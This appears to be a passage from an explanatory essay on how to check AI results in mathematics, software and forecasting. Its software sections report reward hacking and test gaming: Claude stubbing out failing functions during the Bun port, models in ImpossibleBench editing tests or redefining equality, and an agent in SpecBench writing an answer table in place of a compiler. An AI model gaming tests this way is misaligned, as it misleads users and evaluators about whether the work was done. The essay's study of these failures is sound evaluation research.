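The symbol ℕ stands for the whole numbers from 0 upwards and ℚ for fractions. In Lean, division must give an answer for every pair of numbers, so by convention anything divided by zero is zero. This is normally harmless, because Lean's theorems about division require a nonzero divisor where one is needed. It matters if someone writing a statement forgets a case.

| Change to the statement | What follows | Result |
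|---|---|---|
| None | 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20, and so on | The real conjecture |
| "n ≠ 1" instead of "n ≥ 2" | For n = 0, the left side is 4/0 = 0 and the right side is positive | False, with a disproof of a few lines |
| "4" instead of "(4 : ℚ)" | Lean divides whole numbers and rounds down, so 4/5 and 1/2 are both 0 | True, since a = b = c = 2 works for every n above 4 |

With the last change, the cases n = 2, 3 and 4 are also easy. For n = 2, the left side is 2, and the right side can be 1/1 + 1/1 + 1/2, which also equals 2 because 1/2 rounds down to 0. An AI could therefore "disprove" the conjecture after one slip and "prove" it after another, and the kernel would correctly accept both proofs.

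A human error of this kind misled people in late 2025, when an AI prover called Aristotle solved number 124 on a list of Erdős's problems within hours. Erdős had stated the problem in three papers and left out a key condition in two of them. Aristotle solved the version without that condition, which, as the mathematician Terence Tao pointed out, follows from a known result.

A handful of the Lean statements in the October release had technical faults that were easy to fix, according to Quanta Magazine. Johan Commelin, who directs the initiative that maintains Mathlib, told the magazine that some of the formal versions appeared to prove less than the papers claimed, or only parts of it, though he had not confirmed this himself. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems, according to Leech and colleagues.

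The statement of a surprising result needs especially careful reading. On 26 October OpenAI announced that its AI had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture on which many claims about hard problems depend. The Lean version was public, but *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) noted that people still had to check what the formal statement meant. Proving some simple facts about the definitions is a useful precaution. For example, a correct definition of a unique game should make it possible to prove that the maximum number of constraints that can be satisfied in the second version of the x, y, z puzzle above is two.

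Judging whether a formal statement matches the intended problem still takes expertise, but specialists can do it because humans posed the problem and know what they meant. It would be harder if an AI proposed its own conjectures about objects it had defined.

### Evidence that outsiders can test

Some mathematical records can be checked without a proof checker. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions of an equation such as y² = x³ − 2. The point (3, 5) is on this curve because 25 = 27 − 2. The line that touches the curve there meets it again at (1.29, 0.383), and drawing more lines through known points gives infinitely many more points whose coordinates are fractions. The rank of a curve is, roughly, the number of starting points needed to reach all such points this way. This curve has rank 1, and curves of high rank are very hard to find.

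Anthropic's model Claude found curves of rank at least 30 and at least 31 in August 2026. The previous advance had taken humans 18 years, according to Spektrum's *Zahlentheorie*. In October the mathematicians Noam Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li took the record with a curve of rank at least 32. *Rank ≥ 32* (Dujella, 2026) lists its equation and 32 points, some with coordinates of more than 50 digits. Anyone can check the result without knowing how the curve was found. They can put the points into the equation and see whether both sides agree. A standard calculation then combines the points into one number, which is zero if they are not independent.

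The points show that the rank is at least 32, but they do not rule out a higher rank. According to the Mastodon account theHigherGeometer (2026), the rank is exactly 32 if the generalized Riemann hypothesis and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture are both true. Examples can prove that something exists, and a counterexample can refute a general claim, but only 78 of the 372 results in OpenAI's October release were counterexamples. Most of the others are general statements that no list of examples could prove.

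On 2 December 2026, Google DeepMind posted a proof of another general statement, a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. Whole numbers factor into primes in only one way, but in a number system that includes √−5, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). Each such system has a class group, a finite set of elements that can be multiplied together and that measures how badly unique factorization fails. For systems built on the square root of a negative number, Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted in 1984 that an average of exactly two elements per class group, including 1 itself, give 1 when raised to the fifth power. They made the same prediction for every other odd prime, and Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn had already proved the case of three in 1971. A computer can work out the average for millions of systems, but the prediction is about the limit as their number grows without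 end, so it needs a proof.

DeepMind's AI agents, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano, proved the case of five. The lab reported that Lean had accepted the main theorems, but it did not publish the Lean files with the papers. Faisal (2026) reported in *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* that the files were still missing on 5 December. Without them, outsiders can read the two papers' 261 pages but cannot rerun the check or see exactly which statement Lean accepted.

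Even a public certificate does not show how much of a proof the AI found by itself. DeepMind credits its system with the initial discovery and the later advances, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026). But Pagano, who guided the agents, is an expert in this area. He and Peter Koymans proved a related conjecture about an old equation, and Ellenberg counts their proof among three main advances in a survey of the field. To measure what Pagano's guidance added, someone would have to run the agents again without it. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of its October proofs.

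A certificate doesn't establish that a theorem is new, either. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems, but the model had only found solutions that other people had already published (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

### Which theorems are worth proving

Lean's certification of a proof doesn't show that the result is important. Lean would certify that 7,919 is prime as readily as it certified the Unique Games proof. *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) argues that mathematicians used to judge importance mostly by whether a result overcame a notorious obstacle or served an established goal. Now that machines can overcome such obstacles on demand, Braverman thinks mathematicians have to decide openly what they value. Outsiders may accuse them of changing their standards, but he considers that part of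 the job. He compares mathematicians to appraisers, whom nobody would blame for lowering the price of gold if someone learned to make it cheaply.

The October release shows how much a score can depend on someone's view of what matters. Leech and colleagues report that it includes apparent proofs of 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, but AI systems drew up that ranking. A theorem's later use is some evidence of its importance, and four other papers in the release cite the result on the zeta function. Since the same model wrote all of them, the citations show that the result is useful for proving more theorems, but they are much weaker evidence that mathematicians will care about it.

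Braverman holds that a machine cannot decide what matters to people. That seems right, but a machine might still learn to predict it, and testers can compare an AI's choice of research questions with experts' choices. The comparison is difficult because mathematicians want different things from a proof. A proof of the Unique Games Conjecture would be enough for someone who only wants to know whether to keep looking for a better approximation to Max-Cut, but someone who wants to understand why the conjecture is true may still have years of reading ahead.

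## Software judged by its tests

Most programs have no formal statement of what they should do, so a proof checker has nothing to check them against. Programmers rely on tests instead. A unit test runs a small part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the answer the programmer expects. Programmers collect these tests, along with larger ones that run the whole program, in a test suite that a computer can run after every change.

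Suppose a function for identifying leap years passes its tests if it returns "yes" for 2024 and 2000 and "no" for 2023. A function that only checks whether the year is divisible by 4 would pass, but it would also return "yes" for 1900, which wasn't a leap year. The tests don't cover the rule that century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400, so running them again would never reveal the error.

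### Moving Bun to another language

Bun is a tool for running and packaging programs written in JavaScript and TypeScript. Anthropic bought it in December 2025, and its creator, Jarred Sumner, now works there. In May 2026, Sumner supervised Claude as it translated Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) reports that the old version had 535,496 lines, not counting comments, and that the new one replaced it in the main codebase after 11 days.

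Such a translation, called a port, has an unusually small specification gap, because the old program already defines most of what the new one should do. Bun's tests were also written in TypeScript rather than Zig, so they ran unchanged on the new version. On one Linux system they made 1,386,826 checks. The table shows who checked what.

| Check | Who or what did it | Extent or result |
|---|---|---|
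| Compiling | The Rust compiler | About 16,000 errors at first |
| Review of each change | Two copies of Claude, told to find faults and shown only the change | Caught bugs in code that compiled and looked plausible |
| Test suite | Automated runs on six platforms | 972 test files failed at first, 23 two days later, and finally none |
| Reading | Sumner | Much of the new code beside the old, and samples of the reviewers' work |
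| Security review, after the merge | Claude Code Security | 11 rounds |
| Automatically generated inputs, after the merge | A program called a fuzzer | 100 billion runs, about 15 proposed fixes |

Sumner also confirmed that the tests were running and that nobody had skipped or deleted any. He had reason to check, because when he had asked Claude to get the code to compile, it began replacing functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins, and he had to change its instructions.

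The port introduced 19 known regressions, things that had worked before and no longer did, and the team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, the Zig code added a file to a list inside an "assert", a command that checks whether something is true. Zig always runs the code inside an assert, but the Rust command Claude chose runs it only in versions for developers. In the version for users, the file was never added to the list, and a feature for reloading web pages broke. In another case, Claude left a placeholder of 64 where the old code had 2,048. This cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that some real projects exceeded but evidently no test did.

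One test failed because the Rust version of Bun was better than the old one. The test used a file with 25,000 levels of nesting and required an error, so it treated a weakness of the old version as correct behavior. The Rust version needed less memory per level and read the file without an error.

Some evidence comes from outside the test suite. The software company Prisma reports a comparison that ran the same script on both versions. The Zig version leaked memory and passed 900 megabytes after about 96 rounds, while the Rust version peaked at about 118 megabytes after 4,096 rounds.

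### What a thousand passes show

Suppose a tester draws 1,000 inputs at random from those that users send, and a program handles all of them correctly. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^1000. For p = 0.3%,

0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05

so a program that fails more often than this would have less than a 5% chance of passing every test. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. A service with a million requests a day could still fail on almost 3,000 of them. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the tester would need about three million passes in a row.

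Random tests are not useful for checking how a program handles rare inputs. If one input in 100,000 makes the program delete a customer's files, 1,000 random tests will miss the problem 99% of the time. Random tests are even less useful for hostile inputs, since an attacker who finds the one input that opens a security hole can send it every time.

This formula does not apply to Bun's 1.4 million checks, so they don't show that Bun fails about twice in a million uses, because programmers chose the checks and many of them exercise the same code. A fuzzer generates unusual inputs that nobody thought to include in the tests. Bun's fuzzer found bugs in code that had passed every test.

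### Faulty tests in SWE-bench

Programmers usually work from a description of a problem, without a finished program to copy. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, takes such problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The AI system gets the description and the code, and its change, or patch, counts as correct if it passes a set of hidden tests. Some of these tests fail before the change and others already pass, but all of them must pass afterwards. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers filter out faulty tasks, which left the 500 tasks that make up SWE-bench Verified.

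SWE-bench Verified still contained many faulty tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task and found serious flaws in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the description never mentioned. One test required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used another name would fail. In 18.8%, the tests checked work beyond the task described. For instance, one description mentioned only one of the three problems that the original programmer had fixed, but the tests checked all three.

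The 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of the benchmark. If correct solutions usually fail them, a flawless programmer working only from the descriptions would score about 84%, and a higher score would suggest guessing or memory. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks the company considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's written reasoning included, from memory, the name of a required setting that appeared in the project's later release notes. All the leading models OpenAI tested could reproduce, for some tasks, the original fix or exact wording from the description.

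Wrong patches can also pass tests. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that the benchmark runs only the test files that the original fix changed, so it may miss damage elsewhere. In that study, which *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) summarizes, researchers ran all of the projects' tests on 877 patches that had passed, and 68 (8%) failed. For 260 patches, they then generated inputs on which the patch and the human fix gave different results. They examined 77 of these patches by hand and judged 22 wrong and four right. They couldn't decide about the other 51, and deciding what counts as correct is often the hardest part of writing a better test. In a separate 2025 audit, correcting the software that reads the test results was enough to change the verdict on 79 patches.

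OpenAI advised others to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with larger tasks, but later withdrew the advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are also broken. The best models had scored 80.3%, so even if they passed every sound task, they must have passed at least about a third of the broken ones. Lax tests probably explain some of these passes, since human reviewers named incomplete testing as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks.

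### What maintainers reject

A project may not want a patch even if it works. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the research group METR asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects (the programmers who decide what goes into each project) to review 296 AI-written patches as they would any contribution. The study covers 95 tasks and five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

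The maintainers didn't know who had written each patch, and METR mixed in 47 human fixes that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers approved only 68% of the human fixes, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%. A model with approved patches on 34% of tasks would score 50%. After this correction, the models still averaged 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the automated tests, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

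Some rejected patches did not fix the problem, and others broke unrelated code. Better tests could have caught both kinds of failure. But maintainers also rejected patches for poor code quality, because they were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions, and a test of the program's behaviour cannot detect these faults.

The result probably understates what the models could do. Human contributors normally revise their work after review, while the models had one attempt, and METR thinks better instructions would fix many of the quality problems. The models are also more than a year old. The 68% also shows how much maintainers disagree with their own projects' earlier decisions. They seem to disagree mostly about final details, since they rated about 85% of the human fixes as at least 80% of the way to acceptable.

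### Passing by cheating

When an AI system can see the tests, passing them may be easier than doing the task. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured this kind of reward hacking by altering tests so that they contradicted the task description. For example, a test might require a function that should recognize primes to report that 7 is not prime. The models had instructions not to change the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any pass meant that the model had cheated.

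GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered SWE-bench tasks in which one expected answer was wrong, but only 2.9% of similarly altered short programming puzzles. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognized the test and returned the expected answer, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison came out true. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to almost nothing, but the models then did worse on the original tasks. Letting the model hand the problem to a human reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% on a version with tests that contradicted each other, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

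These tasks left no honest way to pass, so the rates don't show how often models cheat in ordinary work. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used 30 tasks that could be passed honestly, such as writing a database. It let AI agents see tests of each feature but not tests that combined features. One agent, told to write a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions), instead produced a 2,900-line table of the answers to the visible tests. The table scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the hidden ones. An earlier attempt in the same run was a real compiler that scored 53% and 43%, but the automatic search selected the table because it ranked attempts by their visible score.

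Deliberate tricks like this were rare. More often, features worked separately but failed together. Zhao and colleagues count any difference between the two scores as reward hacking, which seems too broad, since a program that was unfinished but involved no cheating would show one too. One of their cases is better described as a specification gap. A compiler that Claude wrote under human supervision passed a standard suite of over 900 programs but only 83.3% of the hidden tests, mainly because it accepted invalid code. The standard suite contained only valid programs, so it didn't test whether the compiler would reject invalid ones.

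### What superhuman programming would look like

Speed and cost are the easiest parts to measure. Sumner estimates that the port would have taken three engineers about a year. Claude took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. That suggests a large advantage over humans, but the one-year figure is an estimate by an employee of Anthropic, which sells Claude, and nobody will have engineers repeat the port to check it. The port also tested translation more than design, since Claude could follow the old program's structure.

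Testers can measure a program's speed directly. *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) describes a new Bun tool that checks TypeScript code for certain mistakes. The tool passes all of TypeScript's conformance tests and checks the 10,947 files of a popular code editor in 1.75 seconds. The tool it copies takes 12.58 seconds with default settings and 5.88 seconds with more parallel work. If an AI kept producing programs that passed the same tests as the best human-written ones and ran faster, it would be superhuman at that kind of work, even if its code looked strange.

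Maintainability, meaning how easily programmers can understand and change the code later, is harder to judge. Sumner writes that to him and his team, the new code feels very similar to the old. Critics are less impressed, though not all of them are neutral. One critic, Andrew Kelley, created Zig, which lost a prominent user when Bun left. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026), he recalls that Sumner, when he joined the Zig community, tackled problems he wasn't yet equipped to solve, with mediocre results.

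The published numbers don't settle the dispute. *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* (Lockwood, 2026) reports that changes proposed by Bun's bot and still awaiting a decision rose from 1,277 to 2,475 in 18 days. This backlog could mean that the code has problems, or only that the bot is productive. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, counted 15,800 changes by the bot in a month and 790 by Sumner. The first stable version with the Rust code came out on 20 August, three months after the merge, and Bun (2026) lists over 2,900 fixed issues since version 1.3.

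It would be better to measure how long future changes take and how many bugs they cause. Those results will take years, and nobody will know how the Zig version would have done over the same period. A tester could give comparable teams the same changes to make in two versions of a program, but this would be expensive and would miss problems that build up slowly. As AI agents write and review more of the code, projects may also change what they accept, METR notes. If AI also does most of the maintenance, code that human experts find hard to follow may be perfectly good.

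### Proofs in place of tests

For some properties, a proof can replace tests. Sumner chose Rust because its compiler rejects code that could use memory after releasing it, a common cause of crashes and security holes. This guarantee holds for every possible input, except in code that programmers mark as unsafe, which is about 4% of Bun's Rust code.

*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to what a program does. For each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, AI agents used Lean and two other verifiers to write a formal specification and prove that a version of the correct fix satisfies it. One task is to fix a chart that cuts off part of its data. The specification requires every data point to lie within the chart's limits and each limit to touch a point. Without the second condition, a program could pass by drawing an enormous chart with the data in one corner.

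Claude Opus 4.8 passed the ordinary hidden tests on 85.0% of the tasks. Other AI agents then searched for inputs on which its patches behaved differently from the human fix, and counting those differences as failures lowered the pass rate to 58.2%. Some of the differences may be harmless, as the 51 undecided patches in the 2025 study suggest, so 58.2% probably understates how often the patches were correct. When Claude received the correct formal specification, it passed the hidden tests on 95.1% of tasks, averaged over the three verifiers. Also requiring a proof lowered this by only 0.9 points.

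Claude did no better than before when it had to write the specification itself. In a separate test of specification writing, AI auditors accepted only 56% of its specifications. Usually, the rejected ones covered only part of what the task required, which is the same specification gap in a formal language. The proofs also rely on assumptions about the code that the fix left unchanged, and on the verified version matching the Python patch. Ma and colleagues used tests and AI auditors to check both, because they could prove neither.

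The method was also tried on 266 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. On 22 of these, none of the three verifiers could express what the fix had changed, mostly because the programmers had only renamed or moved code. Such changes are meant to help whoever works on the code next and don't alter how the program behaves.

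## Forecasts scored against what happened

Hurricane forecasts can be checked without a specially written test, because the storm's actual path is known within days. The US National Hurricane Center predicts a storm's position up to five days ahead, and the track error is the distance between the predicted position and the actual one. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports the errors for the 2026 season up to 6 September, in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. Google DeepMind's AI model beat the center's official track forecasts by as much as 30% at five days. The two were about equally accurate on storm strength, where a method that blends several models and corrects for their biases did better than either.

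Few comparisons outside games are this clean. The center issues a new forecast every six hours while a storm lasts, so a season yields hundreds of them, and each can be checked within five days. Satellites and aircraft locate the storm, so the score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the forecast. The forecast also has no effect on the storm's path. Testers can use a simple baseline, a prediction based on what past storms did and what the current one has been doing. According to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), DeepMind's model improved on that baseline more than any other main track model in 2025, and the official forecast came second.

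The hundreds of forecasts are not all independent tests, because a model that gets a storm wrong on Monday will often get it wrong again on Tuesday. The official forecasts are also partly informed by AI, since the center's forecasters began using DeepMind's model in 2025, according to *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026). Even after seeing the model's forecasts and making their own adjustments, the forecasters were less accurate than the model on average.

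Some of that gap is deliberate. A forecast that swings back and forth is hard to plan an evacuation around, so the center's forecasters adjust theirs gradually and give up some accuracy. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September, DeepMind's model had much smaller track errors than the official forecast, but Lowry notes that its predictions jumped around at first. Track error does not penalize those jumps, so it is a slightly incomplete measure of how useful a forecast is.

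### Scoring a probability

Someone who forecasts whether a government will fall by June can only give a probability. If the forecaster says 70% and the government survives, the forecast may still have been a good one. The most common measure is the Brier score,

(p − y)²

where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% earns 0.25.

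Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance is 70%. The table shows the score she should expect from four possible answers.

| Answer | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

A forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting her true belief, whatever it is. If she believes an event has probability q and answers p, her expected squared error is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on her answer, and it is zero only when p = q. Counting how often she was on the right side of 50% gives her no such incentive, because 51% and 99% count the same.

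Average Brier scores give little weight to rare events, as Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) show in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. In their example, half the questions are coin flips and half concern events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who foresees every rare event but knows nothing about the coin flips averages about 0.125. One who has no insight into the rare events but scores 0.15 on the coin flips averages about 0.10, and so appears better, even though the first would be more useful to anyone worried about catastrophes.

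### How many questions a comparison needs

Luck has a large effect on Brier scores, so testers have two forecasters answer the same questions and look at the difference between their scores on each one. Suppose these differences have a standard deviation of 0.15 and one forecaster is truly better by 0.01 on average. After n independent questions, the average difference has a standard error of 0.15/√n. To have an 80% chance of detecting the lead at the usual 5% significance level, the testers need the lead to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the 80%). This gives

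n = (2.8 × 0.15 / 0.01)² = 42² ≈ 1,760 questions.

A difference of this size can reflect a year of AI progress. On ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with top human forecasters, a leading model from October 2024 had a Brier score of 0.117 and one tested a year later had 0.102, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. With the same scatter, detecting that improvement would take almost 800 questions.

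### AI systems against superforecasters

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, on two kinds of question. Dataset questions come from data series such as share prices, and market questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best of these systems was built by the company Cassi AI. A test of whether it and the superforecasters were equally accurate gave a p-value of 0.41, so chance could easily explain the remaining gap. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before.

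However, the humans and the current AI systems did not answer the same questions. The superforecasters made their forecasts once, in July 2024, and ForecastBench compares scores across different questions by adjusting for difficulty. The institute warns that this extrapolation becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares continuously improving AI systems with a fixed human baseline. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the superforecasters had many questions, little time and no teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the objections are fair.

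For each market question, both sides also saw a market price that was ten days old by the time forecasts were due. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated how a forecaster would score by submitting that price as the forecast. The scores below are from August 2026, and perfect foresight would score 100.

| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
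| Anyone who submits the price shown | 70.9 |
| ForecastBench's own AI models, shown the price | 68.1 |
| The same models, not shown the price | 51.5 |
| Anyone who always answers 50% | 50 |

ForecastBench's own models would have scored better by repeating the market price than by making their own forecasts. Of the 527 entries Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Scores from different dates are not comparable, because the scale depends on how hard the whole pool of questions is. Dominus found that the superforecasters' score fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6, although none of the forecasts had changed.

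The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a more direct comparison, in which professional forecasters ("Pros") and AI bots answer the same questions. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the design for spring 2026. Ten Pros had three days for each of 99 questions, such as what American petrol would cost in April, and could discuss them with each other. The bots answered in the last hour and a half without seeing the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus picked the ten best bots by their results on other questions, so that luck on the 99 could not decide who made the team, and then combined each side's forecasts. For a question that resolves "yes", the bots' score is

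100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

so a negative score means that the bots gave the actual outcome a lower probability. The last column of the table translates each season's average into an example. The summer figures come from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

| Season | Bots' average score | 95% interval | Bots' probability where the Pros gave 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
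| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 44.7% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 | 45.7% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 41.9% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 40.9% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | p = 0.935 | 49.9% |

The Pros were still nominally ahead in the summer, but if scores vary as much as they did in the spring, confirming a true lead of 0.26 points would take about 38,000 questions. Individual Pros have kept more of an edge. Nine of the ten beat every bot in the spring, and four of the ten did in the summer. AI systems probably now match the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within months, but neither benchmark shows that they are superhuman. The human baseline is also becoming less purely human. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that top forecasters already use AI for research.

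Profits are another outcome check, and they are harder to earn by copying, because a trader who only repeats the market price makes nothing. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Winning sixteen double-or-nothing bets in a row would produce that gain, and at even odds the chance of doing so is 1 in 65,536. If the figures are right, luck is an unlikely explanation, although traders who lost their $35 are less likely to talk about it.

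### Leaked answers

ForecastBench and Metaculus use questions about the future, so forecasts can't be scored until the results are known. Many researchers avoid the wait by backtesting, which means having a system forecast events that have already happened as if the date were earlier. The answers can then leak to the system in several ways, which Paleka and colleagues catalogue.

The most obvious leak is through training data. Developers publish a cutoff date after which their model supposedly has no information, but these dates are not exact. One version of GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023 and answered that it had no knowledge of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This may have been a guess, since newspapers were already discussing a visit in October.

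Search engines also leak information about later events, even when testers restrict them to old pages. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returned results about American politics, although the date had no special political meaning until the attack on the US Capitol in 2021. The search engine had learned the association later and applied it to the old pages.

Sometimes a question reveals its answer. Take a question written in 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A system that knows it is being tested in 2025 can deduce that the answer is no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and a "yes" could not yet have been confirmed. In one published set of backtesting questions, at least 10% were trivial for this kind of reason.

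Even a faint memory of the outcome can distort a backtest. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model leakage as moving the forecast part of the way towards what happened. Suppose that, without leakage, a system would give 40% to an event that did happen, for a Brier score of 0.36. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to 100%, it becomes 70%, and the score falls by three quarters to 0.09 because the Brier score squares the error.

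Testers usually look for leakage by checking whether a model does better on events from before its cutoff than on later ones. Zhang and Stadie ran a version of this check on five leading models, using only questions that resolved after their cutoffs, so none could have memorized the answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions, which made them look contaminated. A model legitimately knows more about the weeks just after its cutoff than about the following year, and the check cannot distinguish this from leakage. Testers do better to look for a sudden drop in accuracy at the cutoff, since legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, or to compare the model with a similar one that cannot have seen the answers.

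Asking about the future prevents these leaks but doesn't stop a system from copying human forecasts. When GPT-4.5 was given the market prices on ForecastBench, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them. Claiming that such a system matches human forecasters is close to circular. Paleka and colleagues therefore recommend giving every system the crowd's forecast and measuring only how much the system improves on it.

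### Questions that move together

The figure of 1,760 questions is valid only if the questions are independent, and questions about politics and economics rarely are. In September 2024, the answers to many questions about 2025 depended on who would win the American presidential election. Paleka and colleagues point out that an honest forecaster would have averaged over both possible winners, while a gambler could have picked one and answered every question as if that candidate had won. Because the election was close, the gambler had about an even chance of a very high score, so a leaderboard with many entrants will probably have a lucky gambler at the top. The winner of one human contest in 2022 admitted that he had structured his answers to maximize his chance of winning.

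Correlation also makes a large test much less informative than it looks. If the score differences on any two questions had a correlation of only 0.01, 1,760 questions would provide about as much information as 95 independent ones, and adding more questions could never raise that above 100. Real questions form clusters, so the loss is usually smaller, but a war or a pandemic can affect almost all of them at once. Repeating the comparison over separate periods, with new forecasts each time, helps keep a single event from deciding every result. The Metaculus seasons do this, so two near-ties in a row are more convincing than a near-tie in one tournament with twice as many questions.

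### Forecasts that never get a score

ForecastBench includes questions with horizons of up to ten years, but most of those that have resolved are short-term. There is even less evidence about accuracy over longer horizons. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about long-term risks from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that only 38 near-term questions had resolved by mid-2025, and that the two groups were about equally accurate on them. Their disagreements about later decades have not yet been scored. Accuracy over three years is at best a proxy for accuracy over fifty, because a forecaster can be good at judging how slowly things usually change but bad at judging when they will change completely. Predictions about which research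 will succeed often take a long time to resolve too.

Waiting for the outcome would not settle much about forecasts of rare catastrophes. Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster a 1% chance this century and another gives it 10%. If it doesn't happen, their Brier scores are 0.0001 and 0.01, but the second forecaster may well have been right despite the worse score. Showing which forecaster is more accurate would require their forecasts on many comparable risks. If the disaster is human extinction and it happens, nobody will be left to score the forecasts.

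A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true. Suppose a system predicts a 70% chance that inflation will fall below 3% if the central bank raises interest rates, and a 40% chance if it does not. The bank can do only one of these, so testers have to discard the other forecast. Advice to the bank depends on the difference between the two probabilities, which testers can't check because they never observe what would have happened under the other choice. A system could therefore have an excellent record on the forecasts whose conditions came true and still be wrong about how the bank's decisions affect inflation.

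### Catching contradictions without an answer key

Testers can sometimes show that forecasts are wrong before the outcomes are known. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a system that puts Argentina's chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup at 50%. A team must survive the group stage to win, so Argentina's chance of surviving it must be at least as high. If the system puts that chance at 40%, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, although the check doesn't show which.

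Such a contradiction costs points whatever happens. Changing both forecasts to 45% would improve the sum of the two Brier scores in every case.

| What Argentina does | Score with 50% and 40% | Score with 45% and 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Wins the tournament | 0.61 | 0.605 |
| Survives the group stage but doesn't win | 0.61 | 0.505 |
| Goes out in the group stage | 0.41 | 0.405 |

Fluri and colleagues found many contradictions in forecasts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now old models. For instance, the models predicted that sporting records would get worse in some later years, which is impossible because a record stands until someone beats it.

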